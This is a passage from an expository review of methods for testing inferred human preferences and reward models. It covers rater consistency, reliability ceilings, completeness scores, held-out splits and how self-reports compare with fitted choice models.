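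*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. But it measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so the preference was no longer known in advance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a rule for the best achievable gain, which grows roughly as

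√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. The rule fitted their experiments closely, including some in which they added noise to the gold labels. But that noise followed the logistic model, so the test doesn't cover labellers like the film-watcher, who sometimes ignore a feature altogether.

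### People who are paid or taught to have a preference

Experimenters can also give real people a known preference. Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory of doing this with money, called induced value. An experimenter might promise to buy a token from one participant for $5 and from another for $4, then let them bid for tokens. The first participant earns $2 if she gets one for $3. A method given only the bids should infer that a token is worth $5 to her. If the winner pays her own bid, she has a reason to bid less than $5, perhaps $4, and a method that equates bids with values will underestimate what the token is worth to her.

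The technique requires that people always want more money. Smith later added that participants must understand how their choices affect their pay, and that the pay must outweigh other concerns, such as effort. Someone who enjoys winning auctions may rationally bid above $5, and then the experimenter no longer knows her full preference. Economists also use a related design to diagnose mistakes in risky choice, with tasks that involve no risk.

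In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a reward function through a driving game. Each move subtracted at least one point, a coin added 1, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

The researchers considered two main choice models. Under the usual one in RLHF, people prefer the path with more total points. Under the other, they prefer the path with less regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best possible play. For example, three moves that each collect a coin score 0 in total, while three moves along an empty road score −3. If the road leads to the destination and the coins lead away from it, people would prefer the coins under the first model and the road under the second.

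The researchers tried to bring people's comparisons closer to each model by displaying the relevant points, training people to calculate them, and rewording the question. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model predicted correctly, assuming people always choose the path the model favours.

| Intervention | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying points | Total points | 48.6 | 75.3 |
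| Displaying points | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Total points | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | Total points | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | Total points | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Without any intervention, the usual model predicted only 49% to 60% of the comparisons, even though the participants had learned the rewards and passed a comprehension test. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could attribute much of this failure to the choice model. For total points, just changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made a significant difference.

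Closer agreement with a choice model usually, but not always, helped the researchers infer the rewards. They fitted a reward function to each set of comparisons, worked out the best driving under it, and scored that driving by the true rewards. After training on total points, the driving scored worse than without training. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in identifying rewards from total points.

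Small groups and exclusions also limit the evidence. Each group analyzed had nine or ten people, except when points were displayed. In the main training experiment, the researchers discarded data from 9 of 19 people in the untrained group but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. They removed anyone who failed the comprehension test or ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. Projects that collect opinions on chatbot answers seldom have such clear grounds for excluding people.

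People trained on total points also rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. In the game, the researchers could check whether following the rule helped recover the rewards. A developer who trains raters to judge chatbot answers by a rule has no such check, and may learn the rule instead of the raters' preferences.

### A deeper value and a surface preference

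Even perfectly consistent choices can fit two explanations equally well. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed language models a series of choices by a simulated user who might, for example, always prefer a formal AI assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. They then swapped the styles and asked whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The benchmark counts the informal assistant as the correct answer because it treats avoiding harm as the user's deeper value and formality as a surface preference.

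The nine models gave value-based answers at an average rate of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Individual models scored between 0.23 and 0.40, and increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

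Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with human participants. When told which value a user preferred, participants predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. When told which value and style each option was meant to express, they matched the descriptions to the options with 98% accuracy. But participants didn't have to infer the value from the ambiguous examples in either check, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30.

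A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake, either. Someone who has chosen the formal assistant forty times may simply like formality, and the other answer is correct only because the researchers stipulated it. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable, but they found that the models still scored below chance when told to follow it. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests they struggled to infer the value from the choices.

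The swap is useful even when nobody has specified a right answer, because it shows which explanation a method has learned. If raters mostly chose answers that were both longer and more accurate, a developer can test the reward model on short accurate answers paired with long inaccurate ones.

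## Testing against choices the method has not seen

Nobody knows a real person's preferences in advance, but a researcher can record the person's choices, hide some from the method and check whether it predicts the hidden ones. The method's score depends heavily on which choices the researcher hides, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how consistently people choose.

### Which choices to hold out

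*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the simplest way to test a method on choices it has not seen. The researcher splits the data into a training set and a test set, fits the method to the first and measures its errors on the second. This matters most for flexible methods such as neural networks, which can memorise quirks of the training data and then predict new choices badly. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the choices into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until every part has been the test set once. A researcher who tries several versions of a method also needs a third set of choices for picking the best one, because if she picks it on the test set, its score there will be partly due to luck.

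A random split is the easiest test to set up, but other tests are more demanding. The table shows what each one would mean for Nora, the film-watcher.

| Choices held out | What a good score is evidence of | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of all choices | The method can fill gaps in familiar data | Scattered evenings from the same months |
| Every choice involving certain items | It can handle options it has never seen | All pairs that include a new release |
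| Every choice by certain people | It works for people outside the training data | Other subscribers |
| Every choice after a certain date | Its predictions last | Next month's evenings |
| Choices made in a changed setting | It has learned more than habits tied to one situation | Films she picks a day ahead |

A random split often leaves the same items in both the training and test sets. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) analysed 23,137 moves in 486 simple games and split the moves at random, so the training data usually included other people's moves in the same game. That suited the paper's question of how well a model predicts play in a known set of games. In a related study, Fudenberg and Liang kept whole games out of the training data, which tests whether predictions carry over to new games. Anyone testing a reward model has to make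 the same decision about prompts. If answers to one prompt appear in both sets, a good score may not carry over to prompts the model has never seen.

When a method is tested on new people, the main question is what information it has about them before it predicts. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27%. A method given none of a person's choices can therefore do little more than predict the average, so testers who hold out whole people should report how many of each person's choices the method is given first.

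Changing the setting can reverse the ranking of two methods. Andrews and colleagues, whose work Liang reviews, trained models of risk preference on one dataset and tested them on another. Flexible machine learning methods predicted better than economic models within a dataset but worse across datasets. The economic models had the advantage when the training and test data contained different lotteries. A changed setting also gives a tester the best chance of telling apart models that make similar predictions but imply different values, such as the models of the party guest and her chips.

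Researchers can search for items on which a method will probably fail. One model of play in games assumes that people choose the best reply to an opponent they expect to move at random. It predicted behaviour in existing experiments very well, but those experiments had mostly used games that happened to suit it. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognise games where the model did badly, generated new games of that kind and paid people to play them. The model predicted play in these games poorly, and a different model better explained the regular patterns in how people played.

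### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of choices for which the method gave the chosen option the higher probability. Log loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the method gave to the person's choice. A lower log loss is better, and a method that always assigns each option 50% gets 0.693. Developers use the same penalty to train reward models.

Suppose Nora picks the thriller on 69 of 100 held-out evenings. One method gives the thriller a probability of 0.69 every time, and another gives it 0.99. Both have an accuracy of 69%, but the first has a log loss of 0.62 and the second 1.43, which is worse than giving each film a probability of 0.5. The second method ranks the films correctly but greatly exaggerates how much Nora prefers the thriller. In the logistic model, a probability of 0.99 implies a utility gap of 4.6 between the films, when the true gap is 0.8.

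Accuracy is enough for a service that only needs to put the more likely film first. Log loss is the better score when someone will use the sizes of the inferred utilities, for instance to weigh Nora's preference against her flatmate's. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate log loss. One choice that the method gave a probability of 0.0001 adds as much to the total as about 13 choices that it gave a probability of 0.5.

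### The reliability ceiling

A tester can estimate the reliability ceiling from how often people repeat their own choices. If people see the same pairs of options twice and choose the same option 78% of the time, the best possible accuracy can be higher than 78%.

For each pair, let q be the probability that the person picks the option they are more likely to pick, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. The best possible method always predicts that option and is right with probability q. Its accuracy over all pairs is the average of q. To repeat a choice, the person has to pick the likelier option twice or the less likely one twice, so the repeat rate for the pair is

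r = q² + (1 − q)².

The researcher knows only that r averages 0.78, and different mixtures of easy and hard pairs can produce that average.

Accuracy can be highest when all the pairs are equally hard. Solving the equation for r = 0.78 gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.78 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.56) / 2 ≈ 0.874.

An uneven mixture cannot do better than this. The curve of q against r flattens as r rises, so pairs whose r varies around an average of 0.78 have a lower average q than pairs that all have an r of 0.78.

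The lower bound follows from the difference q − r = (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is never negative when q is between 0.5 and 1. The average of q is therefore at least the average of r, which is 0.78. The two averages are equal if people are certain about 56% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 44%. They then repeat all of their choices in the first group and half of those in the second, for a total of 78%, and the best method predicts the same share correctly.

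So the ceiling lies between 78% and about 87.4%. A model with 70% accuracy is 20 points above chance. It has closed about 53% of the gap between chance and the ceiling if the ceiling is 87.4% (20/37.4), or about 71% if the ceiling is 78% (20/28). The same formula gives a ceiling between 68% and 80% for the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who made the same choice in 68% of repeated comparisons of AI answers. A reward model that scored 75% on such data might be close to the ceiling, or even above it, which would make the score suspect.

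A researcher who wants a narrower range has to show each pair at least four times. Three showings don't help, because people would give three identical answers 67% of the time whether all the pairs were equally hard or people were certain about some and guessing on the rest. With four showings, they would give identical answers to 58% of the pairs in the first case and 61.5% in the second.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent and that q is the same both times. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, the repeat rate and the ceiling are both too high. If some people really change their minds, the repeat rate underestimates how well a method could predict either set of answers alone. The repeated pairs also have to be typical of the test set. The ceiling applies to a method that predicts each person's answers separately, whereas a pooled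 model also loses accuracy wherever people disagree.

### Completeness

Economists use a related calculation that works for any measure of error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a model's completeness as

(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_irreducible).

E_naive is the error of a simple rule such as guessing at random, E_model is the model's error on held-out data, and E_irreducible is the lowest error any method could achieve with the same information. A model that does no better than the simple rule has a completeness of 0, and one that reaches the lowest achievable error has a completeness of 1. The figures of 53% and 71% above are completeness scores, with random guessing as the simple rule.

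The difficult part is estimating the irreducible error. When many people have answered the same few questions, a researcher can estimate it with a lookup table, which uses no theory and predicts the average or most common answer to each question in the training data. Fudenberg and colleagues did this for three kinds of behaviour. In the first, 179 Swiss students stated the smallest sure payment they would take instead of each of 50 lotteries. The model was prospect theory, in which people can misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. In the second, people played simple games, and the model assumed that they reason to different depths about their opponents. In the third, people tried to invent sequences that looked like coin tosses, and the model assumed that they switch between heads and tails too often.

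| Task | Naive error | Model's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no clearly bad move | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where cooperating would pay much more | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly good move | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

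The error is the share of moves the model got wrong for games, and the average squared difference between prediction and answer for the other tasks. An error of 68.43 is close to the lowest possible using the prizes and probabilities alone, though it sounds poor. Raw error can mislead, as in the first two rows for games. The model made fewer mistakes in the second set of games than in the first only because people's moves there were easier to predict.

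The "irreducible" error is irreducible only with the information in the table. The lotteries model made the same predictions for all 179 students, so much of the remaining error came from differences between them. In the 2019 version of the work, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted how 71 held-out people would value the other 45. Using group averages, the lookup table had an error of 55.45, well below the supposed minimum of 65.58, though the test data were not identical. A pooled model can therefore be 92% complete and still miss most of the differences between people's preferences.

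A model may also score high on completeness because it is flexible. With enough free parameters, it can fit almost any pattern, including ones no human would produce. Liang explains that Fudenberg and colleagues later measured this flexibility by fitting models to randomly generated behaviour. On their scale, a model that can imitate anything scores 0, and one that does no better on random behaviour than a simple baseline scores 1. Prospect theory scored only 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, so its good fit there is weak evidence that people think the way it describes. A good fit to lotteries with more outcomes would be stronger evidence, because the theory rules out more behaviour there. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a different correction, called probabilistic completeness. It scores a theory on the whole range of predictions the theory allows,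 which lowers the score of a theory that fits well only after someone has tuned its parameters to the data.

### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Schulz and colleagues tried to predict human choices across many tasks with a single model. They further trained a large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or moved to a subject area absent from the training data.

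The paper presents this as evidence that one model can capture human behaviour across a wide range of domains, and suggests that such models could guide new theories of the mind. The critics mostly object to the word "capture". The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall strings of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Others removed or replaced the instructions for some tasks, and found that Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given under the original instructions. It may have been relying on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Held-out participants show the same patterns, so a tester would also need people's real choices under the changed instructions to rule this out.

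Despite these objections, the predictions are useful, because a very accurate model with no theory behind it can reveal that a simpler model is missing something. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games in which a machine learning method predicted people's moves and the standard model did not, and found that people were avoiding risk. Once they added risk aversion to the standard model, it predicted as well as the machine learning method and continued to do so on new data. Centaur could similarly be used to estimate how much predictable behaviour models of preference leave out. But its score does not show what any of the 60,000 people in its data valued, and many of the experiments tested memory or learning, which have little to do with preference.

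### How much the labels depend on the raters

The ceiling shows how much inconsistency limits a score. Inconsistency can also change which answer counts as correct. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed erratic raters from the PluriHarms data, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped, though the paper's appendix makes that figure look less certain.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and recording whether the majority rated it above 50 out of 100 for harm. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The appendix does not include the number of requests simulated. If it was all 150 in the dataset, 17 is 11.3%, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. The reported shift of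 13.2 points in average ratings is the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. PluriHarms grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. Nobody rated the same request twice. By this measure, someone who rates every request about self-harm at 90 looks consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for instructions looks inconsistent, though she may have read more carefully. Li and colleagues wrote requests at eleven levels of harm, so careful raters had good reason to vary their ratings. They also chose 64% of the requests from the middle three levels, where a small change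 in the panel can easily flip the majority.

PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers, provides more direct evidence. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper collects 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. But the researchers selected these cases because the ratings differed, so they do not show how often people contradict themselves. For pairs of similar exchanges, the rate of large differences is 19.9% in the paper's main table but about 55% in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. Many of those pairs contained different replies, so some of the rating differences were probably deliberate.

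Testers can avoid this uncertainty by planning to collect repeat ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would show how often raters overall repeat their answers, to within about 4 percentage points. Twenty repeats from one rater would give that rater's rate to within about 18 points, which is precise enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank the others.

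Removing inconsistent raters from the test data raises the reliability ceiling, so a method's score often improves without any change to the method. The exclusions may also remove people with different views, so a fair report gives the score with and without the exclusions. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether training on the filtered ratings produces a better reward model.

### Noise or a change of view

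The reliability ceiling treats every inconsistent answer as noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for cases where people had changed their minds. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, usually a few days apart. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

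Depending on the comparison, an average of 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from that person's own most common answer. This measure differs from the repeat rate. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time. The measure also makes people who guess look more consistent than they are, because their usual answer is whichever they gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin six times would match her own majority about 66% of the time, so her instability would appear to be 34% rather than 50%.

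Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate logistic model to each of a person's sessions and checked whether the models agreed. They then trained a neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's choices together did worse for every group. Because this pooled model was also of a different type and was trained on a different share of the data, the comparison is only tentative evidence for personalised models.

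When the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, predictions for the least stable group usually got worse as time passed. The rise in errors was significant for three of the four training sessions they tried. A random split would have hidden this, because it puts early and late choices in both the training and test sets.

Falling accuracy could mean that people were adopting new views or that they were getting tired and careless, and the instability score does not distinguish between the two. Suppose two people each see a comparison ten times. One picks patient A four times in a row and then patient B six times in a row. The other makes the same ten picks in no particular order. Both give their most common answer 60% of the time. But a method that predicts each person will repeat her latest answer will, after seeing the first person's initial choice, be wrong about her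 only once. No method can reliably do better than 60% on the second person if her picks are random.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability in their data was more than random noise, partly because people were less stable on comparisons they found harder. This is weak evidence, because noise alone would produce the same pattern. In the logistic model, even someone with fixed values switches most often between options she values almost equally. The paper's evidence about the order of changes is more useful. The people with the most stable answers relied more on a few facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while the least stable group kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

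Repeating comparisons within a session can help show why people's choices change. If people make the same choice in 85% of repeated comparisons within a session but only 78% across sessions, noise that affects each choice independently cannot explain the difference. Something that lasted for most of a session must have affected their choices. It could be a new view or a bad night's sleep, but after a bad night's sleep the old pattern should return in the next session. Even a steady trend is ambiguous, because a person who ends up considering only the patients' waiting time may have worked out what matters to her or found the quickest way to get through 60 comparisons.

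Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely reveal why someone's choices changed, and that researchers should ask people for their reasons. The reason affects which predictions should count as correct. If a person has reconsidered, a good method should follow her later choices. If she is tired, it should stick to her earlier ones, but a test on the later choices would then count its predictions as errors even though they reflect what she values.

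### Strengths and warning signs

Most evaluations centre on held-out choices partly because they are cheap to collect in large numbers, and because other researchers can rerun the test on the same data and get the same score. A method must predict each choice before it is revealed, so a plausible story about the person is not enough to pass. If some choices are repeated, a tester can also tell whether the remaining errors are worth trying to remove.

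A score above the reliability ceiling usually means that test choices have leaked into the training data, or that the repeat rate was measured on harder pairs than those in the test set. A large drop in score from a random split to new items suggests memorisation. A drop at later dates means that the people or their circumstances have changed. If accuracy is good but log loss is bad, the method probably has the order of the options right but the strength of the preferences wrong.

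Other failures don't lower a method's score on held-out choices. Raters may defend an answer they didn't choose if someone secretly swaps it for the one they did, and a reward model that is highly accurate on a benchmark can still train a poor chatbot. The most ordinary case is a choice that a person makes reliably but wishes she didn't. If a streaming service correctly predicts every film Nora watches past midnight, its held-out data will show no errors, but the service will have to ask her whether she wanted to stay up.

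## Testing against what people say they want

Suppose a streaming service fits a choice model to Nora's evening choices, and the model implies that she cares more about reviews than price. When the service asks her, she says the opposite. A psychologist studying self-knowledge would take the model as correct and conclude that Nora misunderstands how she chooses, while a developer testing the model would take Nora's word and conclude that the model is wrong. They could calculate the same correlation from the same numbers, but they couldn't use it to determine which account to believe.

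*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) scored people's reports of how they chose against a model fitted to their choices. Other researchers score models and rankings against people's reports. The reasoning becomes circular if each group assumes that the other's measure is sound. Avoiding this requires evidence that doesn't depend on either measure, such as how well the model and the reports each predict new choices.

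### Forms of self-report

| Form | Typical question | Way of scoring an inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | How important is commute time, from 1 to 9? | Correlate the ratings with the method's weights |
| Stated weights | What percentage of your decision depended on each feature? | Compare the percentages with the method's weights |
| Free text | What would you change about this answer? | Check whether people who ask for something get a higher weight on it |
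| Satisfaction survey | Do you want to see posts like this one? | Check whether people want the items that the method ranks highest |
| Hypothetical choice | Which of these two lives would you prefer? | Count correct predictions, as with held-out choices |

Importance ratings are quick to collect, but they let people call everything important. Stated weights force a trade-off, because the percentages must add up to 100. But this also means that anyone who overstates one weight has to understate another, which can create misleading correlations. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) corrects for this by taking the logarithm of each weight and subtracting the person's average.

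The weight inferred for a feature also depends on the options people saw. Cash and Oppenheimer calculate this weight in the standard way, dividing the difference in utility between the feature's best and worst versions by the sum of those differences for all features. Suppose a home buyer loses 0.1 units of utility for each extra minute of commuting, and the largest home on offer gives her 2 units more than the smallest. If commutes range from 10 to 50 minutes, commuting has a weight of 4/(4 + 2), or 67%. If they range from 10 to 20 minutes, its weight is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so her answer to a general question about how much commuting matters cannot match both weights. Cash and Oppenheimer avoid this problem by asking people about the particular choices they have just made.

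Hypothetical choices are useful when real ones are rare or hard to interpret. Economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but the people who take those jobs are not typical, and most people judge small risks badly. For these reasons, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that revealed preferences are not automatically better evidence than stated ones. They had 2,907 Americans choose between pairs of invented life stories that differed in income, lifespan and other respects, then gave the same pairs to the language model GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. After allowing for noise in the human answers, the researchers estimated that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. But nobody had to live the life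 they picked, so the test shows only that the model can predict which lives people say they prefer.

### How well people know why they chose

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. Participants in their studies could not accurately report what had influenced their opinion of a film or their choice of socks. The two suggested that people explain a choice with a plausible theory of what should have mattered, which can be right but is wrong when the real influence is not obvious.

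Morris and colleagues studied choices in which participants could see the possible influences. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described in a table of nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature. The researchers fitted choice models to the 100 choices, using a procedure that had passed a parameter recovery test, and compared the results with the reports.

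| Result | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most heavily weighted features only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported all three shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

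The averages in the first row include people who relied on a single feature and could get a correlation near 1 just by naming it. They made up about half the participants in the home studies and 15% in the film study, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. People were less accurate about shortcuts than about weights, though guessing would have given the right combination only about 17% of the time.

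Morris and colleagues paid other people to infer the weights from the same choices, to test whether the choosers knew something that an outsider could not work out. The choosers' own reports were more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. So the choosers were probably not just applying common theories about homes and films, although they might have drawn on memories of past choices, which the observers did not have. Decision scientists had expected the choosers' reports to be less accurate than they were. The 147 who were told about the home studies forecast a correlation of 0.44 on average, and the highest forecast, made by three of them, was 0.80.

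These results don't refute Nisbett and Wilson, who were concerned with influences that people fail to notice. In the newer experiments, the table listed nearly everything that could matter, and someone making 100 similar choices has good reason to adopt a simple rule that she can describe later. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may know less about what influences them when nobody lists the features. Testers can trust someone's report about features she deliberately compared more than her denial that the order of the options affected her.

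Cash and Oppenheimer tested reports and fitted weights on the same new choices. In their first study, 239 people chose among three hypothetical homes 14 times, then did so again with different homes a day or two later. After each session they stated how much weight they had given to each of six features. Their stated weights correlated with the fitted weights at only about 0.54, which sounds like limited self-knowledge. But the fitted weights were themselves unstable. They had a correlation of 0.47 between the two sessions, compared with 0.76 for the stated weights. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the expected correlation between them is at most

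√(0.76 × 0.47) ≈ 0.60,

even if both measure exactly the same thing. The observed 0.54 is about 90% of that limit. The limit would be higher if people's preferences really changed overnight, because stated and fitted weights from the same session would then have changed together.

The fitted weights predicted 93% of the choices used to fit them, but only about 83% of the choices from the other session. Stated weights predicted about 81% of those, compared with 33% for guessing. Asking people for six percentages therefore worked almost as well as fitting a statistical model to their choices. However, the predictions from stated weights also relied partly on choices, because the researchers used each person's choices to determine which commute times or home sizes she liked best.

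### Survey questions that stand in for paid choices

Measuring people's attitudes to risk through paid choices takes time and money, so many economists use survey questions instead. They accept a question if its answers predict paid choices, a test called experimental validation. Armin Falk and colleagues developed the best-known set of questions with 409 students at the University of Bonn. The students answered survey questions and made the corresponding paid choices a week apart, and the researchers selected the questions that best predicted the choices. One of these questions is how willing people are to take risks in general. The answers to it correlate with the smallest sure payment people will accept in place of a lottery.

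Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, compared answers to such questions with paid choices in eight datasets covering about 13,000 people. The questions concerned risk, impatience, altruism, trust, reciprocity and willingness to punish unfairness. Even after the researchers corrected for noise, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.35 and averaged about two-thirds of those Falk and colleagues had found. Answers about risk correlated more strongly with how much money people gave to another participant than with their paid choices about risk. When the researchers ranked US states by residents' average answers and by their average choices, the two rankings were not significantly related for any of the six preferences.

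Some of the mismatch may come from the questions. The one on impatience asks whether people tend to postpone things they would do better to get done right away, while the paid task measures how much money someone needs today to give up a later payment. A person who puts off her tax return may be willing to wait for money. Answering habits also matter, because people with lower scores on a cognitive test more often chose 0, 5 or 10 on the 11-point scale. This can create a link between their answers and their income that has nothing to do with preferences.

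Chapman and colleagues also show that a high correlation does not make two measures interchangeable. Survey answers and paid choices could correlate at 0.9, an excellent validation result, while income correlates at +0.22 with the choices and −0.22 with the answers. A researcher who used the survey question to test whether richer people take more risks would then wrongly conclude that they take fewer.

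Researchers in this area conventionally treat paid choices as the standard, but these have problems too. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries. By the square-root calculation above, the expected correlation between two such measures is at most about 0.39. Chapman and colleagues corrected for noise by asking the same questions twice in one survey, so that kind of noise cannot explain the weak correlations they found. However, their main correction does not remove differences that last for a day or a week. Bagaïni and colleagues also found low agreement between different measures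 of risk preference, and question whether they all measure the same thing.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI answers

Developers who personalise chatbots face the same uncertainty about what a survey answer measures. The PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, records both what people said they wanted from AI and how they rated its answers. Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety from 0 to 100, then held up to seven conversations each. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite answer on seven of the same qualities and explained why they had chosen it.

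Chen and colleagues compared three measures of a quality, using 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 participants. They found that people's priorities matched their ratings on one measure but not on another. Many participants had called nearly everything important, with average importance ratings of 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality. The researchers therefore calculated relative priorities by comparing each importance rating with the person's own average. The table shows how strongly these relative priorities predicted what people rewarded on each measure.

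| Measure of a quality | Example for factuality | Average link with priorities | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Feature combination fitted to perceptions | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other participants' perceptions | How factual other people found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.23 |

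These figures are rating points, not correlations. On the last measure, if one person's relative priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher than another's, a one-standard-deviation advantage in that quality raised the first person's rating of an answer by 0.85 points more than the second's. That is a small effect on a 100-point scale.

The researchers chose text features to match the wording of the survey. They measured safety by counting cautious phrases, and helpfulness by calculating how similar the answer's meaning was to the prompt's. Anyone can inspect these measures, but most were only weakly related to what participants perceived. For example, participants did not find answers with more cautious phrases safer.

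The feature combinations instead give more weight to features that help predict how participants rated their chosen answers on the quality in question. The last measure gives every answer from the same model the same score, regardless of the text, based on how other people perceived the answers they had chosen from that model. To keep the test separate, Chen and colleagues built both perception-based measures on half of the participants and applied them to the other half.

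Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote it. People also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual. Someone who says she wants factual answers may therefore rate longer ones higher without having said she likes length.

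People's written comments helped predict how much they rewarded length, but their relative priorities for the seven qualities did not detectably do so. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, even when the researchers counted only earlier requests. If the trend extends that far, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would reward length about 6 points less, enough to cancel the average effect. The comments are incomplete evidence because the rules for finding requests caught only about a fifth of those a human coder identified.

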